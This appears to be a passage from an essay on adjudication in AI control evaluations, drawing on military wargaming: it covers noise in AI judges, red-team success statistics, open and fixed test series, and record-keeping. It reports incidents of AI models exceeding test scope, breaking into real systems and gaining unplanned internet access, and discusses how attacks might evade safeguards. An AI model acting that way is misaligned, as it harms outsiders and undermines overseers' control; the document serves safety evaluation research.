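Another argument for light adjudication is that people can question a human ruling. An article in War on the Rocks says that an umpire's reasoning about a missile attack is transparent and open to debate, whereas people often accept a model's answer without question. But the air commanders in Rubel's story did question the model, and his umpires could not always explain their rulings, so their reasoning was not always transparent.

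The strongest reply to Sepinsky is that a game's effect on its sponsor doesn't show whether its results are true. Downes-Martin warns that badly handled games produce results that are "seductively compelling" but unreliable, and such a game would do very well by Sepinsky's standard. Millennium Challenge greatly affected officers who believed it had validated their concepts. Sepinsky also relies on his own recollection of which games made sponsors think. He doesn't count them or check whether the sponsors' later decisions were any good.

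This reply does not justify detail for its own sake. RAND's simulation was very detailed, which is partly why one bad number could go unnoticed for years. A simple game with the right few numbers would have served the students better.

Control evaluations also differ from most of Sepinsky's games in the size of the player and adjudication errors. Evaluators can run the AI hundreds of times, and it may be the same model the developer plans to use, although an AI told to play a villain may not act like one that has its own reasons for doing harm. If repetition cuts the uncertainty about the player to 5 points and adjudication still contributes 20, halving the adjudication error reduces the total from 20.6 to 11.2.

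Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps laboratory made a similar distinction at the forum between games meant to discover new ideas, which need only plausible outcomes, and games meant to test something, which need fine-grained adjudication. His laboratory rarely runs the second kind and usually hands such questions to specialists in modelling or experiments. A control evaluation is a test in his sense, so its designers can borrow the professionals' methods for running a panel, but they should not accept a result just because it is plausible.

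## One set of moves ruled on by four methods, 2026

None of the speakers at the 2022 forum reported having different adjudicators rule on the same moves. In October 2026 Epstein published an experiment that did so, with AI judges in place of human umpires. Epstein took 378 actions from nine finished games and kept the dice roll that had decided each one. He then had every action ruled on again using a rule book, single AI judges and a panel of four AI judges.

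### AI referees

Until a few years ago, software could referee only games with a fixed menu of moves. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program in which players may propose anything and a language model determines what happens. The program prompts the model to combine the players' plans into a story of the next month. The prompt also says "Include unexpected consequences", which makes the model add events that no player ordered. This is almost entirely free adjudication, and no two runs come out the same.

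Hogan and Brennen ran a border crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each of three pairs of AI leaders. War broke out once when both leaders put peace first, four times when only one did, and 14 times when neither did. The leaders' aims clearly mattered. But every run had new plans as well as a new ruling, so we can't tell from the counts how often the referee would have ruled differently on the same plans.

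Military schools and a university research laboratory have since tried most of the older styles with AI:

- **Free, with human editing.** At the US Army War College, a language model compared the two sides' plans and recommended an outcome. According to War Room (2025), the college's online journal, the staff let it choose its own criteria, decided the large battles themselves and edited out its inventions.
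- **Semi-rigid.** At the army's Command and General Staff College, an AI agent ruled with the help of probability tables, and officers corrected it, for instance when it underestimated enemy missile salvoes. Staff and students write in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* that they finished nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand finished one or two.
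- **Rigid.** Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* lets users talk to a language model but leaves the adjudication to a physics-based simulation.

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a trial in which AI running a whole game alone told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. The AI followed the rules much better once the staff had rewritten them in a structured format. None of these groups reports a second ruling on the same moves, so readers can't tell how much of a result came from the referee.

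### The rule book and its rivals

Epstein's games are about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Seven parties, including the AI lab, the investigators and a regulator, follow a fixed script over six one-month turns. There are nine games, one for each pairing of three standards of evidence with three sets of dice rolls, and each game has 42 actions.

Every action comes with the odds of success that the player claims, and with arguments for and against. The adjudicator turns these into a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus the modifier, reaches the difficulty. Under the rigid method, two formulas set the numbers:

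- Difficulty = (100 − claimed percentage) ÷ 5, rounded, plus 1, and kept between 1 and 20.
- Modifier = arguments for minus arguments against, up to 3 in either direction, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

In the paper's example, a player claims a 60% chance and the die shows 10. The difficulty is 40 ÷ 5 + 1, or 9. A modifier of +2 brings the total to 12, which beats 9, so the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action and roll, set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the action failed.

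The rule book's ruling required a roll of 7 or more, a 70% chance, and Gemini's required 12 or more, a 45% chance. The two rulings give different results on rolls of 7 to 11 and the same result on the other 15, so a 25-point gap in the odds changes the result a quarter of the time. Many disagreements between adjudicators therefore don't show up in the results.

The rigid method here is unusual because it starts from the player's own claim, whereas Reisswitz took his casualty figures from shooting tests, however badly they turned out. A player who claims a 90% chance of success and lists three more arguments for than against succeeds on any roll except a 1, which always fails. The players' claims averaged 58.5%, but their odds under the rule book averaged 74.3%. The difficulty formula alone roughly reproduces the claimed odds, so nearly all of the extra 16 percentage points must come from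 the modifiers. An AI judge that departs from this rule book may be correcting an exaggerated claim.

Three other methods ruled on the same 378 actions:

- **Semi-rigid.** One AI judge may adjust the rule book's numbers within limits.
- **Free.** One AI judge sets the difficulty from its own view of the action and treats the player's odds as just another claim.
- **Panel.** Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6, from four different developers, each rule freely without seeing the others' answers. The median of their odds decides.

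The single judges were Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They received the same information under the semi-rigid and free methods, so the two methods differed only in how freely the judges could set the numbers.

Epstein measured how closely each adjudicator's difficulty followed the player's claimed odds. A correlation of −1 means that the difficulty follows the claim exactly, as it does by design under the rule book. Gemini scored −0.93 under the semi-rigid method and −0.31 under the free one, and the panel scored close to zero. Whether adjudicators should ignore the claims depends on how honestly players state their odds. They probably should in a control exercise, where the red team would like its attacks to look dangerous.

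The players never reacted to the new rulings. If they had, a different result in the second month would have led to different moves in the third, and nobody could have told which later changes came from the adjudicator. The fixed script avoids this problem, but it limits the experiment to single rulings.

### How often a judge disagrees with itself

About six weeks after the first rulings, the same two judges ruled on everything again. The table gives the share of results that changed.

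| Comparison | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 rules twice | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules twice | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini replaces Opus | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Change to expect from noise alone | 4.4% | 14.7% |

The top two rows are the noise floors. Opus changed about 60 of the 378 results when it ruled freely and about 11 when it started from the rule book. Epstein admits that a judge with a fixed starting point would be expected to vary less, so the finding is the size of the difference. Opus varied less with the rule book in all nine games. Gemini did so in six and varied equally under both methods in the other three.

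Copying the rule book does not fully explain why the judges were steady. Opus kept the rule book's difficulty on only 16% of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with 93% for Gemini, yet Opus was the steadier judge. It often departed from the rules, but in much the same way each time.

Replacing one judge with the other changed slightly more results than rerunning the same judge did. Two judges with identical views would still disagree about as often as each disagrees with itself, so Epstein compares the swap with the average of their noise floors. The swap exceeds this average by 3.3 percentage points under the semi-rigid method and 2.8 under the free one. With only nine games, a check that leaves out one game at a time can't rule out zero for either figure. Evaluators who switched free judges and saw 17.5% of their results change might well blame the new judge, although most of the change would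 have appeared without the switch.

Running Opus inside an agent program instead of through a plain request changed 14.6% of free rulings. This was no more than Opus's own noise, so the comparison doesn't show whether the software around the judge matters.

Other measurements suggest that noise depends heavily on the judge and the task. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four AI judges compare pairs of answers ten times each, with the randomness setting at zero. On one set of 5,000 comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a different verdict in 0.13% of repeats and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5.2%, about 40 times as often. These judges had no rule book to start from, but they only had to pick the better answer or call a tie, whereas Epstein's judges had to put odds on an action and ran at their providers' default settings. The free method's 14 to 16% is therefore a poor guide to how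 noisy another AI judge will be.

Replacing the judge can also matter more than it did here. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at a high randomness setting, but with each other only 76% of the time.

### A steady pass count over changing results

The rule book passed 271 of the 378 actions, and the panel passed 279. Someone who compared only these totals would conclude that the two adjudicators nearly always agreed, but they gave different results on 40 actions. For the totals to differ by only 8, the panel must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The same arithmetic gives the middle columns for the other judges. (The Opus rows are for the agent program.)

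| Adjudicator | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule book | – | – | 271 |
| Opus, semi-rigid | 3 | 16 | 258 |
| Gemini, semi-rigid | 13 | 5 | 279 |
| Opus, free | 28 | 19 | 280 |
| Gemini, free | 12 | 32 | 251 |
| Panel | 24 | 16 | 279 |

The free judges' own inconsistency would account for a little over half of their change from the rule book. Nobody ran the panel twice, so its inconsistency is unknown, and some of its 40 changes might disappear on a second run.

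A control evaluation can go wrong in this way when it compares safeguards. Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts against safeguard A and 100 against safeguard B, and 30 succeed against each under the rule book. An AI judge then changes ten failures against A to successes and ten successes against B to failures. The red team still succeeds in 60 of 200 attempts, but A now lets through 40% of attacks and B only 20%, so the judge's changes lead the developer to choose B.

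The changes matter even with a single safeguard, because the developer will try to fix whatever let the successful attacks through. If two judges both report a 30% success rate but count different attacks as successful, engineers would try to fix different weaknesses depending on which judge they followed.

Changes scattered at random over many items largely cancel out. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari found that about 5% of individual verdicts changed from one run to the next, but the same five of the ten AI models made the top five in all ten runs. Noisier judges were less reliable even on the totals. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three changed between runs at least half the time on one test.

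### Findings that rest on few rulings

Epstein traced each of the original exercise's four published findings to the rulings that produced it. The last column below covers every AI judge and panel, including the repeat runs.

| Finding | Rulings behind it | Games where it held, by the rule book | Range under AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
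| The lab gives outside investigators access | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes the earlier ones' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| The investigators name a weakness they share with the sceptics | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

The last two findings each depend on one particular action succeeding. A script may include that action once or twice in a game, so a single changed ruling can reverse the finding for that game. When Epstein ran some of the judges a second time, the finding about the next generation of agents changed for all of them, rising for one and falling for the others.

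The condition on future agents depends on whether a running total, calculated from about 21 rulings per game, reaches a threshold. In a simplified version, each successful action adds 5 points, 15 of the 21 succeed, and the total of 75 clears a threshold of 60. A judge that changes 12% of results will change two or three of them, probably not all in the same direction, but the total falls below 60 only after a net loss of four successes. The finding would be much more fragile if the original total were 60, or if the judge were consistently harsher than the rule book.

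Epstein hypothesizes a link between the number of rulings behind a finding and how sturdy it is, but four findings are too few to do much more than suggest one. The finding based on 11 rulings shifted less than the one based on 15, and no more than the one based on 76. How close each finding was to reversing probably mattered as well. The calculation also holds the players' moves fixed, whereas in a live game, reversing an early ruling could change much of what followed.

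Even so, evaluators can easily count the rulings, and the main conclusion of a large exercise may depend on very few of them. If a red team makes 1,000 attempts and an AI judge has to decide whether three doubtful ones caused serious harm, the claim that no attack succeeded depends on those three rulings. People could examine all three in an afternoon.

### Panel disagreement and missing "not sure" votes

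The panel departed from the rule book about as often when its members agreed as when they disagreed. It did so on 9.1% of actions where their odds were close together, 10.9% where they were moderately spread and 10.5% where they were far apart. Epstein had predicted that the panel's results would be least reliable where its members disagreed most. If that had been true, an AI control team could have used disagreement to choose which cases to send to human experts.

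This test was weaker than it sounds, because it compared the panel's results with the rule book's. The three groups contain 4, 27 and 9 changed results, which together make up the panel's 40 departures from the rules. The spread did not predict where the panel would disagree with a formula based on the players' claims. It might still predict where the panel would disagree with itself, but checking that would require running the panel again.

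The judges on the panel could also answer "not sure", an option that Epstein borrowed from voting methods for human players. None of the 1,511 answers was a "not sure", which the experiment defined as a stated confidence below 0.4. The lowest confidence was 0.56 and the average was 0.76. The judges seem overconfident, given how often two of them reversed their own free rulings. Forcing judges to consider the option might produce some "not sure" votes, but the judges could just be complying with the instruction.

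Running a judge several times is probably a better way to find doubtful cases than asking it how confident it is. In Ayyagari's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on about 87% of comparisons. An AI control team could run its judge five or ten times on every attack and have people review those on which the verdict varied. This would still miss any attack that the judge got wrong every time.

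The way a panel combines its answers can create false disagreement. On one action the four members gave difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12, which look far apart. Their modifiers were +3, +3, +9 and +6, so the odds they gave were 50, 65, 65 and 75%. An early version of the experiment took the median difficulty and the median modifier separately, so it could pair a difficulty with a modifier that no member had put together. This method gave a different ruling from the median of the odds on 307 of the 378 actions, though many of these differences would not have changed a result.

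Removing one member and recalculating the median changed 3.8% of the panel's results on average, and no member had much more influence than the others. But agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. In a separate medical benchmark that Epstein built, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to a question, and an AI auditor endorsed that answer over the official source's.

### Steady judges can be wrong

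A judge that passes every action has a noise floor of zero. Epstein's experiment could not detect this fault directly, because nobody knows whether any of the 378 actions would have worked. It measured how reproducible the rulings were, and the results give no reason to think that semi-rigid rulings are more realistic than free ones. The rule book is also perfectly reproducible, even though it applies whatever odds the player claims.

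*Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives an example of a judge that was consistent but unreliable. On one test, Qwen 3 8B, a small AI model, was the most consistent of 14 judges when given the same pair of answers again, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of the items. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower for consistency but changed its verdict on only 3.5%.

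Researchers can measure accuracy directly when the game has agreed answers. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 AI models as referees of a role-playing game. The models had to decide whether an action was risky enough to need a dice roll or could succeed without one, and experienced human referees had checked the answer key. On average, the models were wrong 8% of the time. They waived 9.3% of the rolls that the rules required, but demanded an unnecessary roll in fewer than one case in a thousand.

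Almost all the errors therefore favoured the player, and persuasive wording made them more common. The referees were wrong on 3.6% of plainly worded actions and 17% of those written in the most persuasive style. Overall, the best model was wrong 2.5% of the time and the worst 18%, and newer models were not reliably better.

Chen and colleagues tested a narrow skill, and neither of Epstein's two single judges was among their 22 models. But their result shows why a low noise floor is not enough. If an AI judge in a control exercise reads the red team's own description of an attack, it may overrate the attack every time, so rerunning it would not reveal the error. Giving the judge the system's logs instead of either team's account would reduce this risk.

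### The adjudication statement

Epstein proposes publishing a short, eight-item adjudication statement with every evaluation graded by an AI. The paper includes one for its own experiment, but that statement has gaps.

| Item | Epstein's own entry |
|---|---|
| How the judge decides, and how far it may depart from the rubric | The four methods |
| The exact AI, its settings and the software around it | Names and software given; exact versions and settings for randomness not recorded |
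| The rubric and the order of the items | One prompt per method, available on request |
| Agreement between judges | Results changed by each swap |
| The judge's share of the variation in scores | About 1% of the variation in odds |
| Checks by people | None yet |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | 190, 76, 15 and 11 |
| Noise floor | 2.9 to 6.1% semi-rigid, 13.5 to 15.9% free |

The missing versions matter because the repeat runs came six weeks after the first ones. If a provider updated its AI in the meantime, some of the measured noise comes from a change of judge. The 1% in the fifth row means only that the two judges were about equally generous on average. They may still have disagreed about many individual actions.

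The fifth item is easier to fill in when evaluators split the score between a program, which checks everything it can, such as whether a file left a server, and an AI judge, which handles the rest. If the judge controls 15% of a score that adds up points, replacing the judge can change the total by at most 15% of the maximum. This limit is much less reassuring when one doubtful ruling decides whether the safeguards passed.

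Epstein founded the consultancy that built the exercise and could profit if evaluators adopted wargaming methods. But the case for publishing a noise floor doesn't depend on this experiment. Ayyagari, who works at Google and studied ordinary AI leaderboards, also recommends running each judge at least five times, publishing how often verdicts change, and using more than one judge where judges disagree.

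Only the sixth item, checks by people, could show whether the rulings were any good. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI's answers. If a method agreed with them on 80% of the 40, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. That would be precise enough to identify a very bad judge, but not to choose between two fairly good ones. The wargamers may also disagree with each other, and they lack experience of rogue AI agents, just as Verdy's critics thought peacetime umpires lacked experience of battle.

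## Designing a control exercise

The rules limit which moves the red team can make, and even an adjudicator who is always right can rule only on the moves the team makes. Forbidden attacks and mistaken rulings can both distort the result of a control exercise, and an example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be.

### What 300 failures prove

Suppose that the AI in the invented firm tries 300 times to steal money and fails every time. Red may just have been unlucky. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, red would fail 300 times in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a higher chance of success, a clean record would be rarer still. Evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.)

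A 1% success rate may not be low enough. An AI that made 100 such attempts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Evaluators would need about 3,000 runs without a successful attempt to support CeSIA's lifetime limit of 0.1%, even for an AI that tried only once.

These runs also cover only the attacks that the rules permit. Suppose that a fifth of the attacks a real AI would make fall outside the rules, and that those succeed 30% of the time. If permitted attacks succeed 1% of the time, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. More runs hardly change this:

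| Clean runs | Upper limit for permitted attacks | Overall rate at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6.0% |

The last 6 percentage points come entirely from attacks that nobody ran.

The "fifth" depends on how a real AI would choose its attacks. An AI that knew which attack worked best would use it every time and succeed 30% of the time, while one that never thought of it would succeed at most 1% of the time. The same gap in the rules may therefore matter more with each new model, even though the score stays the same.

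A milder version of the problem occurs within the rules. If red spreads its 300 runs evenly over ten strategies, each gets 30, and 30 straight failures only set an upper limit of about 10% on a strategy's success rate. The 1% limit applies to the mixture red used, but a real AI could settle on the best of the ten. A 1% limit for every strategy would take about 3,000 runs.

### An adjudicator who is wrong 2% of the time

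Suppose that red's true success rate is 1%, and that the adjudicator recognises every real win but also scores 2% of failures as wins. In 1,000 runs, red wins 10 times and fails 990 times. The adjudicator scores about 20 of those failures as wins, so the reported success rate is about 3% and about two-thirds of the reported wins are false.

If the safeguards were perfect, the same adjudicator would still report about six wins in 300 runs. The chance of no reported wins would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.2%.

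The adjudicator's errors also make it harder to compare versions. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from 3% to 2.5%, a reduction of one sixth. Evaluators using this adjudicator would need about 17,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 4,700 with a perfect adjudicator.

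Assuming a 2% error rate isn't especially pessimistic. The best AI referee that Chen and colleagues tested made errors slightly more often, though on a different task.

Evaluators could subtract the false wins if they knew the error rate exactly. But if they know only that it lies between 1% and 3%, a reported win rate of 3% could mean a true win rate anywhere from zero to 2%.

It is usually better to have people check every reported win, which here means reading 30 runs instead of 1,000. Missed wins are much harder to find. If the adjudicator also overlooks two of red's ten real wins, those two will be among more than 970 recorded failures, and a random sample of 100 failures would have only about a one-in-five chance of including either. Rerunning the AI judge to flag doubtful cases might find them sooner.

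### An open series, then a fixed one

Red needs freedom to find an attack that the designers overlooked, but evaluators can't measure a success rate while the rules keep changing. It makes sense to hold two series of runs. CSIS did something like this informally when players' surprises led its researchers to design new scenarios and test them. In a control exercise the procedure could be:

1. The control group writes down what counts as harm, how quickly blue must respond to prevent it, and which outer limits protect people outside the exercise.
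2. In the open series, red may propose any strategy. The control group adds people or events when a strategy needs them, and a panel decides outcomes that the rules don't cover. Nobody calculates a success rate, because testers are exploring and will repeat or abandon ideas as they please.
3. The staff list every strategy that red found, write rules for the ones they can stage, and then freeze the rules.
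4. In the fixed series, red repeats each strategy many times under those rules. The evaluators report a rate for each strategy and draw attention to the highest.
5. If someone thinks of a new strategy during the fixed series, the staff write it down and save it for the next open one.

The time limit in the first step can decide the score. In September 2026 an OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In an exercise with a one-hour limit, blue would win if it only had to notice such an event, but lose if it had to stop it.

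In the third step, someone other than the safeguards' developers needs to have the final say on the scenarios, for the reasons raised in the dispute over nuclear plants.

Developers should repair a weakness as soon as the open series exposes it. The fixed series will then test the new safeguards against strategies that red devised for the old ones, so good results would show only that the repairs worked against those strategies. Red would need another open series to look for ways around the repairs.

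A successful open series also makes the safeguards look worse. In the example above, the first 300 runs support a rate of no more than 1%. If red then finds the excluded strategy and the fixed series estimates its success rate at 30%, the overall estimate rises to about 7%, although nothing at the firm has changed. Managers should hear this before the exercise starts, because the nuclear industry reacted to bad results by pressing for an end to the programme that produced them.

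### How many testers, and how different

Suppose each tester in the open series has a 25% chance of finding a particular excluded strategy. If eight testers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 90%. That chance is 68% with four testers and 99% with sixteen.

These figures are too high if the testers think alike. Suppose that testers with the same background share a blind spot, which hides the strategy from all of them half the time. The rest of the time, each has a 50% chance of finding it. Each tester's own chance is still 25%, but the group's chance depends on who is in it:

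| Eight testers | Chance that at least one finds the strategy |
|---|---|
| Eight different backgrounds | 90% |
| Four backgrounds, two testers each | 85% |
| Two backgrounds, four testers each | 72% |
| One background | 50% |

In the bottom row, even a hundred testers would not raise the chance above 50%. Students at Newport played the Japanese side for years and none tried mass suicide attacks, probably in part because they had all received much the same training. Copies of one AI model are likely to have the same problem, so running eight of them is a poor substitute for eight different testers.

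Like panellists, testers should first write down their ideas alone. They can then pool their notes, in case two people each have half of a strategy.

The control group can estimate the 25% by planting a few known weaknesses in the test system and counting how many testers find each one. The estimate will be too high if the planted weaknesses are easier to find than real ones, which seems likely because the people planting them have to think of them first.

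Comparing the lists of two separate teams also gives a rough estimate of how many strategies neither has found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a pond. If one team finds ten strategies, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists, the second team found 40% of the first team's strategies. If it also found 40% of all strategies, there are 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20, in total. The teams have found 14 different ones, so six are still unfound. Similar teams tend to find the same easy strategies, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of what remains too low.

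### Refused moves and other records

The most useful record is a list of the moves that the control group refused. It is probably also the record that staff are most likely to skip. Each entry should give the move, the time and the real reason, because the reason affects what a reader can conclude.

| Reason for refusing | What follows for the risk estimate |
|---|---|
| No AI in the period under study could do it | Leaving it out is justified |
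| It might harm people outside the exercise | The attack is untested and may work |
| The scenario lacks the person or system involved | Untested, and the next scenario could add it |
| Nobody knows how to judge the result | Untested, but a panel could give rough odds |
| The staff have no time or equipment for it | Untested, and a later series could include it |

Most of the reasons Van Riper received in 2002 were practical, like the last one, and had no bearing on whether an enemy would attack.

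The list can also replace the guess about the excluded fifth. If red asks for a forbidden move at some point in 60 of 300 runs, that is some evidence that a fifth of real attempts would go outside the rules. The figure will be too low if testers know the rules and don't bother to ask. To avoid this, the control group could ask testers to write down the strategies they would try first, show them the rules only afterward, and count how many of the strategies the rules forbid. Experts could then estimate each forbidden strategy's chance of success. The estimates would be rough, but leaving these strategies out amounts to treating their chance of success as zero.

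Evaluators should report undecided runs separately, like the nuclear inspectors' "indeterminate" exercises. Suppose that red wins 6 of 300 runs and fails in 282, and the adjudicators can't agree on the other 12. Red's success rate is 2% if all 12 were failures and 6% if all were wins. Evaluators should publish both figures. Dropping the 12 runs gives a single figure, 2.1%, but assumes that red does no better in doubtful runs than in clear ones. It is more plausible that red does better in doubtful runs, because a subtle attack is harder to judge than a clumsy one.

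When the staff change a rule, they should record the date, the old and new wording, and the reason, and report the runs before and after the change separately. A new version of the attacking AI or the AI judge also counts as a change. When the staff overrule a result, they should keep the original result alongside the new one, which the control group in Millennium Challenge did not do.

Complete transcripts let people correct mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The search found three cases but missed a fourth, from January, because it had left out a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. They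 could correct the count only because they had kept the transcripts. A reliable list of which tests had internet access would probably have prevented the omission.

Some entries will be too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a way to handle this. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A control group could likewise publish the number of refused moves and the reasons, without describing the moves. Outsiders couldn't check the details, but they would know how much was missing. Nobody outside the Pentagon could tell that from the public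 account of Millennium Challenge.

### What developers and reviewers do now

Published risk assessments already use parts of this design. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims. The seventh is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which presumably means that the company has not overlooked an important way harm could happen. Arguing for this separately is good practice, because evidence about the listed dangers can't show that the list is complete. A control exercise needs the same kind of argument for the limits it places on moves.

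Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They were not confident that the methods behind the report would have revealed a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a finding of low risk is weak evidence if the methods might have produced it even when the risk was higher. A control group could test its own methods by planting known weaknesses and checking whether the methods find them.

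Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a reviewer who knows that the company can block the review may still write more cautiously. It helps that METR published these terms.

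OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers a model's life from training to public release. As 日本時事新聞 summarises it, the model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, and another before the public can. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment around research models, much as testers would in an open series. OpenAI also replays records of past coding work to see how a new model behaves. This method is repeatable, like a fixed series, but it measures what the model tends to do, not whether the safeguards would stop a determined attack.

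AI testers can work around the clock, but if they all come from one developer, they may share blind spots. In that case, outside testers may add more than their small number suggests. OpenAI brings in outside testers for its most capable models before public release. Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that three weeks of open-ended testing found gaps in the coverage of the company's internal monitoring.

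OpenAI's rules for publishing incidents could apply to exercises. The company investigates any failure of a safeguard, even if it did no damage, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. If people disagree, an internal safety group decides. For a control exercise, it would be better to give that decision to someone outside the company, because a red-team win can embarrass the people who built the safeguards.

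OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls a full safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those used in aviation, an aspiration for now. Developers could include an exercise's success rates in these structured documents, with the list of refused moves beside them.

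### Cost

Two series cost more than one, and good testers are expensive, but spending the same money on more runs may achieve little. Suppose a developer with 300 clean runs can afford either 2,700 more runs or eight independent testers. The extra runs lower the estimate from 6.8% to 6.1%. The testers have a 90% chance of finding the excluded strategy. If they find it and the developer repairs the weakness so that the overall rate falls to 1%, the expected rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6.8%, or 1.6%. Even eight testers with one shared background would lower the expected rate to 3.9%.

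This assumes that the excluded attacks all rely on one strategy and that the repair works, so the real advantage would be smaller. More runs would be the better choice if the rules left out very little. For example, if only one in a thousand attacks were excluded, those attacks would add 0.03 percentage points.

A developer can automate the fixed series and run it again on every new model, so repeating it takes less work. Record-keeping also takes little work. If checking a reported win takes 20 minutes, checking the 30 in the earlier example takes ten hours. A small developer might still be unable to hire eight testers, but several developers could share a standing team, as the nuclear plants do, preferably one they don't manage.

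### Safety

Recent tests give good reason to worry about letting red try anything when red is a working AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a British government test of its Claude Mythos 5 model. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The testers were measuring its ability and had not asked it to play a saboteur. A control exercise deliberately makes the AI hostile, so its designers should expect at least as much trouble.

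The control group can let red propose a strategy without letting it carry out every step. When a step could harm outsiders, the group can stop the AI there and have a panel set the odds of success, as with the clerk's payment. This is somewhat less realistic, because experts' odds are a poor substitute for watching the attack, but it still gives better evidence than leaving the refused move unmentioned.

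The outer limits must be built into the test system as well as written in the rules. In all four cases that Anthropic found in its transcripts, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it real access. Before each series, someone who did not build the test system should check its connections. The staff also need a quick way to stop everything. OpenAI's central control for research jobs can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞.

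A list of successful strategies is dangerous, particularly if it ends up in the training data of a later model. The control group should keep the detailed version away from the public and the AI systems under test. Secrecy makes outside review harder, so a few trusted outsiders would need access to the detailed version.

### Comparability

If every developer's testers invent their own strategies, the results of different developers won't be comparable, and the developer that searches hardest may look the least safe. One company's testers might find eight strategies and report that the best one succeeds 12% of the time, while another's find two and report 3%. A customer or regulator who compares these rates will favour the company that searched less.

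It would help to publish how many testers took part in the search, how long they worked, what access they had and how many planted weaknesses they found. The fixed series could also include a common set of strategies that every developer faces, with the local ones reported separately. Developers would soon prepare for the common set, so an outside body would have to replace some of it each year and keep the new strategies secret until the runs begin. Results could be compared over time only for the strategies that stay the same.

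No such common set exists yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly check. Requiring the whole industry to use one exercise now could make everyone repeat the same omissions.

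There has been some progress towards common methods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) recommends repeating such company-wide assessments periodically, instead of waiting for each model's public release. A regular schedule would suit the fixed series. In October UK AISI set out plans to develop shared technical practices with the industry. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says these could later inform formal standards, but the institute does not want to impose requirements itself. Common forms for refused moves and undecided runs would be an easy start, because developers could agree on them without first agreeing on which attacks to test.
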